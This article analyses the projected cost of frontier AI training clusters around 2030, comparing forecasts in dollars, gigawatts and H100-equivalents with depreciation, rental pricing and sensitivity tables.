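| $35 billion | Bernstein, Blackwell | $3.5 trillion | 29 GW |
| $47 billion | Bernstein, Vera Rubin | $4.7 trillion | 21 GW |
| $60 billion | Nvidia, August 2026 | $6 trillion | 17 GW |

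Nesov's 37 GW is the conversion most favorable to Aschenbrenner, but it is based on a low price of $4 billion for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is close to the cost of the hardware alone. At the full cost of $6 billion, a trillion dollars would buy about 25 GW.

Aschenbrenner's starting price of $50 billion per gigawatt was close to today's, but his trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster depends on that price falling to $10 billion, and a gigawatt has since become more expensive. Cheaper chips alone cannot bring the price down that far, because Bernstein puts the facility at about $15 billion per gigawatt. A company could avoid most of the facility cost by putting new chips into sites it has already paid for, and Nvidia expects the Ohio campus to go through several generations of equipment in 20 years. The racks would still cost $20 billion per gigawatt at Bernstein's Blackwell prices, and about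 $10 billion of that is Nvidia's gross profit. A trillion dollars would therefore buy 100 GW of Blackwell systems only if the buildings and power were already there and Nvidia sold its chips at cost.

A trillion-dollar price is much easier to defend if the target is 100 million H100e, regardless of power. At Vera Rubin's price, they would cost $2.1 trillion and draw about 45 GW. If the next generation repeated Vera Rubin's gains in speed and increase in cost per gigawatt, they would cost $1.3 trillion and draw 21 GW. At the price of Nesov's delayed system, $6,250 per H100e, they would cost $625 billion. Building a cluster of that size for a trillion dollars around 2030 therefore requires one or two more chip generations with similar gains, but the cost of a gigawatt doesn't have to fall.

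The 100 GW figure could also be right if it means the total power of all the world's AI data centers. Nesov thought the figure reasonable because several companies would build training systems and would need other sites to run their models. Huang predicted in June 2026 that about 100 GW of AI data centers would be operating worldwide before the end of the decade and, according to El Financiero, that they would cost several trillion dollars.

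## What a gigawatt costs per year, and how long its chips last

Owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to a 2026 model by Epoch AI. The model assumes a site with 1 GW of IT power that contains only Nvidia's GB200 systems and belongs to a US hyperscaler, one of the few companies that operate the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. An earlier model of a 100-megawatt site with H100 servers gave a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million now. The cost fell more relative to computing speed, from about $15,700 to $6,900 a year per H100e, because a gigawatt can power about 690,000 H100s or, at Abilene's ratio of H100e to power, about 1.24 million H100e of the newer chips.

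### Turning a purchase price into a yearly charge

The capital recovery factor turns the purchase price into equal yearly charges that repay it with a return. If P is the purchase price, A the yearly charge, i the return and n the life in years, the charges must together be worth P on the day of purchase:

P = A/(1 + i) + A/(1 + i)^2 + … + A/(1 + i)^n

Solving for A gives P × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n), and the part that multiplies P is the factor. Suppose hardware costs $100, lasts five years and has to earn 6.4% a year. The factor is then 0.24 and the charge is $24 a year. In the first year, $6.40 of the charge is return and $17.60 repays the purchase. By the fifth year, nearly all of the charge is repayment.

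Epoch AI's own factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities, and both use the average cost of capital in the computer services industry as the return. A factor of 0.24 is also consistent with a life of 5.5 years at a 9% return, or six years at 11.5%. At 9%, a factor of 0.13 corresponds to a life of about 14 years.

Applying these factors to the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses for real sites, of which about $26 billion is hardware, nearly reproduces the model's total:

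| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| IT hardware | 0.24 × $26 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Facility | 0.13 × $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kWh | $0.6 billion |
| Total | | $8.4 billion |

The 1.14 is the ratio of the site's energy use to its computing equipment's energy use, and 0.71 is the site's power utilization. The electricity price is an average of state industrial prices, weighted by the number of data center projects in each state. Epoch AI also counts maintenance, staff, land, water and property tax, so at least one of its own figures must be a little lower than those in the table. It assumes the owner pays no sales tax, because most states exempt data center equipment.

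Epoch AI then changed the life of the IT equipment. The yearly cost rose to about $13 billion with a life of three years and fell to about $7 billion with a life of seven. A return of 9% and $26 billion of hardware give nearly the same results:

| Life of IT equipment | Recovery factor | Yearly cost of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.40 | $12.5 billion |
| 4 years | 0.31 | $10.3 billion |
| 5 years | 0.26 | $8.9 billion |
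| 6 years | 0.22 | $8.1 billion |
| 7 years | 0.20 | $7.4 billion |
| 8 years | 0.18 | $7.0 billion |

Cutting a five-year life by two years adds $3.6 billion a year, while extending it by two years saves only $1.5 billion.

The three-year figure assumes the hardware is worthless after three years. At the rate of decline Cottier and colleagues assumed, three-year-old chips would still be worth 38% of their original price. An owner who sold the hardware for that much would pay a net cost of about $9.5 billion a year instead of $12.5 billion.

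The life of the building has a much smaller effect on annual cost. CFO Dive reported that in July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, with finance chief Amy Hood citing the company's "operating history and expected use of these assets". ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* contrasts the 25 years with an average of 11.3 years that the data center research body Uptime Institute found in 2024. At a 9% return, a $12 billion facility costs $1.2 billion a year over 25 years, $1.5 billion over 15 and $1.7 billion over 11.3.

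AI data centers may become outdated sooner than older data centers did. Lee and Greenbaum (2026) warn in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, that sites designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

### The companies' five to six years

Epoch AI based its server life partly on hyperscalers' accounts, so the $8.5 billion depends on estimates that some investors dispute. The depreciation that companies report spreads the purchase price over the useful life without adding a return. On $26 billion of hardware, equal charges over 5.5 years come to $4.7 billion a year, compared with $6.2 billion under Epoch AI's factor. Assuming a longer life lowers the reported expense and raises the reported profit without changing what the company paid.

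Hyperscalers repeatedly lengthened these depreciation periods. Microsoft extended its period for servers and network equipment from four years to six, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Data Center Hardware Refresh Cutback by Microsoft* (2022). Alphabet, Google's parent, moved to six years in 2023, which TechRadar says cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion.

In January 2025 Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The same month, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the added depreciation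 at $1.4 billion.

The dispute became prominent in late 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". His figure averages $59 billion a year, which is the gap that about $350 billion of hardware would produce if it lasted three years and the companies depreciated it over six.

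Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument in April from the investment strategist Chris Brightman. He argues that an asset is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its operating expenses, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. He thinks AI hardware reaches this point well before five or six years. By this definition, a chip that still works and brings in money can be obsolete.

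*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' estimates of useful life reasonable. Under accounting rules, useful life is how long a company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can correctly report different lives for the same chip. A company that replaces chips early should also subtract their expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. If it expects to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years, its depreciation is $8,000 a year, only a fifth more than the roughly $6,700 for an owner who keeps the chip for six years, until it is worthless.

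Cooper also argues that overlong estimates of equipment life eventually correct themselves, because a company must report a loss when it retires equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such charges when it shortened its equipment's estimated life. The correction can come years later, so it is little help in pricing a cluster now. Cooper's own concern is that US rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, so depreciation on AI infrastructure may be too low in its early years.

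### Wear, rent and replacement

Chips seem to last longer physically than either side's accounting estimates. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026 after nine years, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure.

People who argue that chips have short lives often cite a 9% yearly failure rate. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which faulty chips and memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli notes that Meta counted interruptions, and that most memory errors clear after a restart. At Delta, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. The H100 rate is uncertain because it is based on only two replacements in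 146 days, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to shorten the average life to three years.

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes an unnamed Google architect who says heavily used chips last one to three years. It also quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully in use. Vahdat's statement is better evidence because he was describing chips his company operates.

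Rental prices are better evidence of a chip's economic life. Lee and Greenbaum found that 2026 rents for A100s and H100s were high enough to support useful lives of five to six years or more, though they cautioned that a temporary shortage might be the cause. Epoch AI found that GPU rental prices rose about 30% between January and May 2026, which is consistent with either long useful lives or a temporary shortage.

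Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in October, saying that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, takes this as a sign that investors are wrong to expect chips to lose value quickly. But Zuckerberg attributed the increase to a shortage of computing power, so his remark does not show how long chips would stay valuable without one. According to the Russian-language news report *Nvidia* (2026), Jensen Huang said the same month that software updates had extended the life of Nvidia's chips from about four years to eight or more, though he has an obvious interest in buyers believing this.

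Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes a chip's resale price from the cost of replacing its computing, which can differ widely in a shortage. An H100 bought in 2023 cost about $43,000, including its share of the server and network. Depreciated over six years, it would still have a book value of $21,500 in 2026. A Vera Rubin rack provides the same computing speed for about $14,400 per H100e, a third less than that book value. But few buyers can get Vera Rubin systems in quantity before 2027, and until then the H100 can earn more than its replacement cost would justify.

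How long an owner keeps old chips also depends on whether chips or power are scarcer. A gigawatt of power can run roughly 600,000 H100s, or Vera Rubin systems with the computing speed of 2.24 million H100s. An owner with spare power and too few chips should keep the H100s running. If the site has no spare power, replacing them would nearly quadruple its computing speed, so it could make sense even if customers would still pay to rent the old chips. Rajgopal notes that the newer systems may need different buildings and cooling, which would delay the replacement.

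If the companies' estimates are right, $8.5 billion is a reasonable estimate of what a gigawatt costs per year. The failure data give little reason to assume that chips last only three years, and 2026 rents give none. But those rents reflect a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, older chips could lose value quickly, which would push the yearly cost toward $10 billion.

### What it costs to rent a gigawatt

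Tenants pay more than the owner's cost. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimated that renting a gigawatt of GB300 systems, an updated version of the GB200, costs about $12 billion a year. They used a price of $3 per chip-hour, which they called conservative. That implies 4 billion chip-hours a year, or about 457,000 chips running all the time. For the same number of chips, Epoch AI's $8.5 billion comes to about $2.10 per chip-hour.

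The $12 billion would repay a site, with a 9% return, if its chips lasted a little over three years. A landlord who can charge $3 for that long therefore faces little risk from a short useful life. This assumes that customers rent every chip and that the price holds, but sceptics expect rents to fall early. Epoch AI also took its server prices from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates share an important input.

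Contracts for real capacity cost more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion per gigawatt a year. They expect SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt for large amounts of capacity delivered within three to five months. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is consistent with this range. It would cost about $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power if it covered only Colossus 1, but it also includes part of Colossus 2, so the actual price per gigawatt is lower.

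Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that such prices would repay SpaceX's construction costs in less than a year. But using their own figure of $50 billion per gigawatt for construction, repayment takes a year at the highest prices and 20 months at the lowest, not counting electricity and staff. They think AI companies can afford these prices because, in their simulation, a gigawatt can bring in over $100 billion a year from customers.

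### Four months on a 5 GW system

At Epoch AI's yearly cost, a four-month training run that fills a 5 GW system costs:

5 GW × $8.5 billion × 4/12 ≈ $14 billion

Nesov estimates that the system would cost about $200 billion to build, roughly 14 times as much as its training run. The ratio for GPT-4 was similar, at 20 to 1. Nesov's system would be as fast as 16 million H100s, so in four months at 40% compute utilization it could perform about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, slightly more than the target in Epoch AI's 2025 report.

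Two other methods give nearly the same run cost. Applying Epoch AI's recovery factors and electricity price to Nesov's $140 billion of hardware and $60 billion of facilities gives $44 billion a year, or $15 billion for four months. By the lost-value method, the hardware alone would lose about $14 billion in value over the run. But Nesov's 5 GW is site power and Epoch AI's cost is per gigawatt of IT power, so dividing by 1.14 lowers the original estimate to about $12 billion.

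What the developer actually pays depends on the contract:

| Source of capacity | Per gigawatt-year | Per chip-hour | Four months on 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owner's cost | $8.5 billion | $2.10 | $14 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, ordinary rental | $12 billion | $3.00 | $20 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, OpenAI at Microsoft | $14 billion | $3.50 | $23 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, SpaceX at short notice | $30–50 billion | $7.50–12.50 | $50–83 billion |

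A developer that owns the system can record the run as a $14 billion cost in its accounts, but it must first come up with the $200 billion to build it. The $14 billion figure is correct only if the machines stay in use for the rest of their lives. The system's other eight months that year cost $28 billion, and someone has to use them for experiments, other models or paying customers. If the system stood idle for those eight months, the run would in effect cost $42.5 billion. A developer that had no use for the system after a single run would have spent the full $200 billion, less whatever it could recover by selling or renting out the machines.

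A developer can rent a cluster of ordinary size, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, because the owner can expect to find another tenant later. A 5 GW training system would be the first of its kind, and a cloud company is unlikely to build one unless a customer has promised to pay for most of the system's life. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft is worth $250 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it covers about 7 GW in total, so at $14 billion per gigawatt per year it would pay for a little over two and a half years of full capacity.

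Leases on the buildings can leave the tenant with similar obligations. US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, according to the Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Hyperscalers now sign shorter leases that match the useful life of the chips, with options to renew, but they often have to give the landlord a financial backstop, so they can still owe money after they leave.

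Microsoft's longer assumed building life changes how it accounts for data center leases, but not the rent it pays. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that more of the company's future data center leases will count as operating leases instead of finance leases. A 15-year lease covers a building's whole life if the company assumes 15 years, but only 60% of it if the company assumes 25.

SpaceX's contracts are an exception to long commitments. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google can cancel theirs with 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore bears the risk that the chips will sit idle, which partly explains its high price. Four months at $50 billion per gigawatt-year would cost a third of what SemiAnalysis says the system costs to build. SpaceX could not yet supply 5 GW on these terms. SemiAnalysis expects it to have only about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10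 GW a year later.

Over a longer period, owning can cost less than renting. Feeley points out that a tenant's bill includes the cloud company's profit and does not shrink when the chips are paid off. By Epoch AI's figures, once a gigawatt's hardware has earned back its cost, the owner would need only about $2.3 billion a year for the building, electricity and upkeep, while the tenant in SemiAnalysis's ordinary case would still pay $12 billion a year if rents held. A developer that rented a 5 GW system for five years at that price would commit $300 billion, 50% more than the system costs to build, although the rent would include electricity and the payments would be spread over the five years.

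## The projections in the same units, and how much each assumption moves them

The projections give roughly similar costs for a unit of computing speed around 2030, but they differ far more in how much computing speed one cluster will contain. The table gives power as site power and includes Colossus 2, a real site, for comparison.

| Source | What it prices | Date | H100e | GW | Price | Per H100e | Per GW | Growth per year | Facility included |
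|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | existing site | August 2026 | 1.11 million | about 1.2 | $36 billion | $32,000 | $30 billion | – | yes |
| Dean, Agent-2 | cluster for one run | 2026–2027 | 1.9 million | 1.3 | $50 billion | $26,000 | $38 billion | 3.4 times, H100e | yes |
| Dean, worldwide | all new AI data centers in one year | 2027 | 60 million | 33 | $1 trillion | $16,700 | $30 billion | 1.7 times, dollars | in part |
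| Nesov | training system | 2028 | 16 million | 5 | $200 billion | $12,500 | $40 billion | 2.4 times, power | yes |
| Cottier and colleagues, extended | hardware for the costliest run | start of 2030 | – | – | $400 billion | – | – | 2.5 times, dollars | no |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | hardware for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP | early 2030 | 30 million | 13 | $200 billion | $6,700 | $15 billion | 4.1 times, FLOP | no |
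| Epoch AI, 2025 | hardware of the leading cluster | 2030 | – | 10 | $200 billion | – | $20 billion | 1.9 times, dollars | no |
| Pilz and colleagues | hardware of the leading supercomputer | June 2030 | 20 million | 9 | $200 billion | $10,000 | $22 billion | 1.9 times, dollars | no |
| Aschenbrenner | training cluster | about 2030 | 100 million | 100 | $1 trillion | $10,000 | $10 billion | 3.2 times, H100e | yes |

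Four rows give $200 billion, but the agreement means little because they price different things. That sum buys 16 million H100e in one row and 30 million in another, and those rows are dated two years apart. Only Nesov's figure includes the buildings.

The price per H100e falls steadily over time. To get from $32,000 at Colossus 2 to Aschenbrenner's $10,000 in 2030, speed per dollar has to improve by about a third each year, which is within the range researchers have measured. Nesov's price for 2028 needs about 50% a year, at the fast end of that range.

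Aschenbrenner's cluster costs five times as much as the one that Pilz and colleagues forecast because it has five times the computing speed. Both cost about $10,000 per H100e. The two projections start from nearly the same size in March 2025, when the growth rate in *Situational Awareness* implies a largest cluster of about 196,000 H100e and Colossus had 200,000. From there, Aschenbrenner's projection grows by a factor of 3.2 a year and the Pilz projection by a factor of 2.5, which produces a threefold gap by mid-2030. Rounding and slightly different end dates account for the rest of the fivefold difference.

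Aschenbrenner's figure includes the facility. Adding the facility to the cost of Pilz and colleagues' system brings it to $290 billion, or $14,500 per H100e, and narrows the gap in dollars to about 3.4 times.

### Fixing computation, dollars or power

Anyone who projects the price of a cluster has to decide whether better chips will make a planned amount of computation cheaper or let a company buy more computation with the same money or power.

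Epoch AI's 2024 report fixes the computation, so cheaper chips lower the bill. Pilz and colleagues extend a trend in dollars, so cheaper chips buy a faster machine and leave their $200 billion forecast unchanged. Nesov extends a trend in power. Aschenbrenner fixes each of these quantities at a different point. He fixes the number of H100e in his table, the money when he remarks that a trillion dollars might buy more compute than the table shows, and the power when he discusses a breakthrough in efficiency.

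Suppose that chips in 2030 turned out twice as good as Pilz and colleagues expected. Their system with its facility has 20 million H100e, costs $290 billion and needs 9 GW. The effect of the better chips depends on what the owner holds constant:

| What doubles | Same computation, 20 million H100e | Same budget, $290 billion | Same power, 9 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar of hardware | $190 billion, 9 GW | 31 million H100e, 14 GW | $190 billion, 20 million H100e |
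| Speed per watt | $245 billion, 4.5 GW | 24 million H100e, 5.3 GW | $490 billion, 40 million H100e |
| Both | $145 billion, 4.5 GW | 40 million H100e, 9 GW | $290 billion, 40 million H100e |

More efficient chips lower the cost by $45 billion if the owner wants a fixed amount of computation, but raise it by $200 billion if the owner fills a site of fixed size. The second case resembles the move from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, which raised the cost per gigawatt by a third.

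There are good reasons to treat power as the fixed quantity for the next few years. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that willingness to spend did not seem to be the binding constraint on training clusters, and that people in the industry were asking where to find 10 GW. Pilz and colleagues concluded that power would probably be the main limit on growth. In Epoch AI's 2024 median projection, chip production would be enough for one developer to train on 100 million H100e by 2030, the number in Aschenbrenner's table. Its best guess for the power available to one developer was 8 GW, enough to run about 19 million H100e at the efficiency it expected, which is close to the number that Pilz and colleagues forecast. Running all 100 million would take about 43 GW, near the top of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 GW.

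Training compute and spending on clusters cannot both keep growing at their current rates for long. In Epoch AI's 2025 report, the hardware cost of clusters grows 1.9 times a year, speed per dollar improves 1.3 times a year and runs hardly lengthen, so the compute available for one run grows only about 2.5 times a year. If training compute kept growing 4.5 times a year, it would use up the tenfold spare capacity of the largest company systems in a little under four years. After that, either growth in training compute has to slow to 2.5 times a year or hardware spending has to grow about 3.5 times a year.

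Lee and Greenbaum describe the same choice for the industry as a question of elasticity, meaning how much more buyers use when the price falls. If companies need a fixed amount of computing, cheaper chips reduce total spending. If they respond by training larger models and serving more customers, spending stays about the same, and cheaper chips mainly change who earns the profit. Lee and Greenbaum think the present market is closer to the second case, though that could change as companies spend more of their computing on running models and pay more attention to margins.

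### Seven assumptions about one cluster

Fixing the computation makes it possible to compare all the assumptions, because each one then changes the price. The reference cluster here has to perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, the target in Epoch AI's 2024 report, which assumes six years of growth at 4.1 times a year. Dividing the target by what one H100 achieves during the run, at 8-bit speed, gives the cluster's size. Its costs are:

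Capital cost = H100e × (hardware price + power per H100e × facility cost per unit of power)

Run cost = H100e × yearly cost per H100e × run time in years

| Input | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization and run time | 40%, 145 days | 20 million H100e |
| Hardware price | $35,000 per H100e in March 2025, with speed per dollar improving 1.35 times a year for 5.25 years | $7,250 per H100e, $145 billion |
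| Power | 0.35 kW per H100e | 7 GW |
| Facility | $15 billion per gigawatt | $105 billion |
| Capital cost | hardware + facility | $250 billion |
| Yearly cost | 0.24 × hardware + 0.13 × facility + $3.6 billion of electricity | $52 billion |
| Run cost | 145 days of the yearly cost | $21 billion |

Epoch AI's 2024 report also gives "almost 20M" H100e in its main text, but its $200 billion price is for 30 million. The power figure is between the 0.45 kW per H100e at Vera Rubin sites and the 0.21 kW that another generation with similar gains would reach. The whole site costs $36 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as Bernstein's estimate for Blackwell.

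The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their reference values. The ratio is the highest cost divided by the lowest.

| Assumption | Range | Capital cost | Ratio | Run cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 3.6 to 4.9 times a year | $115–730 billion | 6.4 | $9.5–60 billion | 6.4 |
| Run length | 9 months to 2 months | $130–600 billion | 4.5 | $21 billion | 1 |
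| Compute utilization | 50% to 20% | $200–500 billion | 2.5 | $17–41 billion | 2.5 |
| Gain in speed per dollar | 1.49 to 1.26 times a year | $190–315 billion | 1.6 | $15–27 billion | 1.8 |
| Facility cost | $10 billion to $19 billion per GW | $215–280 billion | 1.3 | $19–22 billion | 1.2 |
| Power per H100e | 0.25 to 0.45 kW | $220–280 billion | 1.3 | $19–23 billion | 1.2 |
| Useful life of hardware | 7 to 3 years | $250 billion | 1 | $18–30 billion | 1.6 |

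Growth in training compute moves both costs the most. The range used for that growth is the 90% interval that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest models of 2018 to 2024. It covers only uncertainty about the past, so the true range for 2030 is wider. Extending a trend in cluster prices is nearly as uncertain, since growth of 2.5 times a year instead of 1.8 raises the 2030 price by a factor of 5.6.

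Run length has the second-largest effect on capital cost but the smallest on run cost, because a longer run on fewer chips takes the same number of chip-hours. Epoch AI used this trade-off in its 2024 report, estimating that a 5 GW campus could complete the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run if the run lasted over 300 days.

Useful life affects the cost of the run but not the purchase price. Assuming that chips last three years instead of the reference 5.5 raises the cost of the run by 43%. A forecaster can therefore ignore depreciation when estimating how much money a developer must raise, but has to take a position on how long chips last when estimating what one model costs. The length of the run doesn't matter for that second estimate.

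Utilization affects both costs equally. The range runs from 20%, which Dean assumed for post-training, to 50%, the top of the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. Using only Epoch AI's range lowers the ratio to 1.7, about the same as for speed per dollar. The wider range matters if reinforcement learning takes up most of a run in 2030.

Improvements in speed per dollar affect a cluster's price less than their prominence in the projections suggests. The hardware alone would cost 2.4 times as much at the slow rate as at the fast one, but the facility makes up 42% of the reference cluster's price and doesn't get cheaper when chips do.

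Facility cost and power per H100e rank near the bottom, but their errors multiply because the cost of the building depends on both. The cluster costs $315 billion with both at the high end and $195 billion with both at the low end, a ratio of 1.6. Aschenbrenner's 1 kW per H100e is far outside the range and would raise the price of the reference cluster to $445 billion, including $300 billion for the facility.

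### Errors that grow with the forecast period

The ranking depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. An error in a yearly rate compounds:

Ratio = (highest rate / lowest rate)^years

Utilization, run length and facility cost each enter the calculation only once, so an error in any of them affects a 2027 price and a 2035 price equally.

| Years ahead | Growth in training compute | Gain in speed per dollar, hardware only | Utilization | Run length |
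|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Uncertainty about growth overtakes uncertainty about utilization after three years and uncertainty about run length after five. For a cluster that opens in 2028, a forecaster therefore learns more from finding out how long the run will last and how well the chips will perform on it than from a better estimate of the growth trend. For a cluster in 2035, the growth rate matters more than any other assumption, and with a 22-fold range the resulting price would be of little use.

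The calculation also applies the starting values only once. If the hardware in March 2025 cost $45,000 per H100e instead of $35,000, the reference cluster would cost about $290 billion. Counting at 16-bit speed would double both costs, a larger effect than any plausible error in the price of buildings would have.

Power per H100e is an exception because the table lists it as a single value, but that value results from years of compounding. If speed per watt improves 1.27 times a year from Colossus's 1.5 kW, the figure for June 2030 is 0.43 kW. At 1.4 times a year, it is 0.26 kW. The difference between these two rates accounts for nearly the whole range in the table.

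### Assumptions that move together

Changing one input at a time is clear but unrealistic, because several of the assumptions depend on one another.

Speed per dollar and speed per watt usually improve together when a new generation of chips arrives. If that progress is slow, the owner pays more for the chips and also needs a larger building to power them. The reference cluster costs about $345 billion if both measures are at the unfavorable ends of their ranges, and about $160 billion if both are at the favorable ends.

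Faster progress lowers the run cost by making hardware cheaper, but raises it by making old hardware obsolete sooner. If speed per dollar grows 1.49 times a year and chips last only three years, the run costs $20 billion. If it grows 1.26 times a year and chips last seven years, the run costs $23 billion. Varied alone, the two assumptions change the run cost by factors of 1.8 and 1.6, but paired this way they change it by a factor of less than 1.2. This is one reason estimates of run cost that use quite different depreciation methods have come out close to one another.

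Longer runs also account for part of the growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year, while their total computation grew more than 4-fold. If training compute grew 4.9-fold a year and runs lengthened to nine months, the cluster would cost about $385 billion, a little over half of the $730 billion in the table.

Growth and chip prices could be linked in either direction, and the direction greatly affects the range of cluster prices. Rapid growth may cause shortages that keep chip prices up, as Dean expected for 2027. In that case the cluster's price ranges from about $90 billion, with slow growth and cheap chips, to $910 billion, with fast growth and expensive chips. Alternatively, cheap chips may lead developers to train larger models. Fast growth would then go with cheap chips, and the range would shrink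 to about $145 billion to $560 billion. Rental prices rose in early 2026 while demand was growing quickly, which supports the first pattern, but hardware also became cheaper per H100e in the same period.

These connections make the uncertainties hard to combine. The reference cluster would cost about $26 billion with every assumption at its cheapest value and about $5.3 trillion with every one at its most expensive, but both combinations are very unlikely. Treating the errors as independent and adding the squares of their logarithms gives a range of roughly $100 billion to $1.5 trillion, which includes every 2030 price in the comparison table, from $200 billion to Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion. This range is a rough guide at best, because the errors are not independent and the ranges for the individual assumptions are not equally reliable.

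### Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion

Lee and Greenbaum did a similar exercise for Goldman Sachs in 2026, but they estimated spending by the whole industry rather than the price of any one cluster. Their baseline is $7.6 trillion of capital spending on AI from 2026 to 2031. They present it as a framework for testing assumptions, not as a forecast.

The baseline starts from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future data center revenue. Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing hardware, then work out how many data centers and how much new power the chips would need. They treat every chip as a Vera Rubin that costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts.

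| Part | 2026–2031 | Share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $5.1 trillion | 67% | estimates of Nvidia's revenue |
| Data centers | $2.1 trillion | 28% | $15 million per megawatt |
| Power supply | $0.4 trillion | 5% | $2,500 per kilowatt |

One gigawatt runs 333,000 chips, which cost about $27 billion. Adding the data center and power supply brings the price of a new gigawatt to about $44 billion, close to the $47 billion Bernstein estimated for Vera Rubin. The model also assumes that the share of chips going into existing buildings rises from 15% in 2026 to 30% in 2031.

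Lee and Greenbaum name four assumptions that matter most for the total: the useful life of chips, the cost of data centers, the mix of chip designs, and delays from shortages of power, labor and equipment. They call useful life the "single most influential variable" for the scale of investment, but their own figures don't support that. When they shorten the life of the chips from seven years to three, total depreciation over the six years rises from $2.2 trillion to $4.0 trillion, but spending on computing hardware stays at $5.1 trillion because the estimates of Nvidia's revenue determine it. As with the reference cluster, useful life changes the yearly charge but not the purchase price.

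A short chip life would raise the industry's capital spending if companies had to replace old chips in addition to their planned purchases. With a three-year life, the chips bought from 2026 to 2028 would need replacing by 2031. They cost nearly $2 trillion, but if speed per dollar improved by a factor of 1.35 a year, the same computing speed would cost about $800 billion three years later. With a four-year life the replacements would cost about $350 billion, and with a life of six years or more there would be none before 2032. These costs are upper estimates, since the revenue forecasts probably include some replacements already. Lee and Greenbaum likewise say that useful life can shift the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

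The cost of data centers has a larger effect. Raising it from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt increases the total from $7.0 trillion to $8.2 trillion, a factor of 1.16. The same change increases the price of the reference cluster by a factor of 1.25. The cluster is more sensitive because it uses the cheaper chips of 2030, which make the building a larger share of the price, and because all its buildings are new.

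Lee and Greenbaum did not vary the growth of chip sales, which their model takes from the analysts. In the baseline, spending grows by a factor of about 1.16 a year. If each year's growth factor were a tenth higher, the six-year total would rise by $2.5 trillion to about $10.2 trillion, more than twice the effect of varying data center costs across their whole range. Growth is therefore the assumption that most affects the projection for the industry, as it is for a single cluster.

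Because the model fixes the dollars spent on chips, a higher chip price lowers its total. Bernstein's $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack is about $126,000 per chip, compared with Lee and Greenbaum's $80,500, although Bernstein may include equipment that they leave out. At $126,000, the same $5.1 trillion would buy about a third fewer chips, which would need fewer buildings and less power, and the total would fall to about $6.7 trillion. The same price increase would raise the cost of a cluster that has to perform a fixed amount of computation. The fixed chip spending also explains why Lee and Greenbaum list memory prices among the things that hardly affect the total, even though those prices add billions of dollars to the cost of each new gigawatt.

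Two other items on that list are the balance between training models and running them, and whether a site generates its own electricity. Power supply is 5% of the total, so doubling its cost would add less than $400 billion. Run length and utilization, which rank second and third in their effect on the reference cluster's capital cost, do not appear in the industry model. A company can build a large cluster for a short run and then use the chips for something else without necessarily changing total spending.

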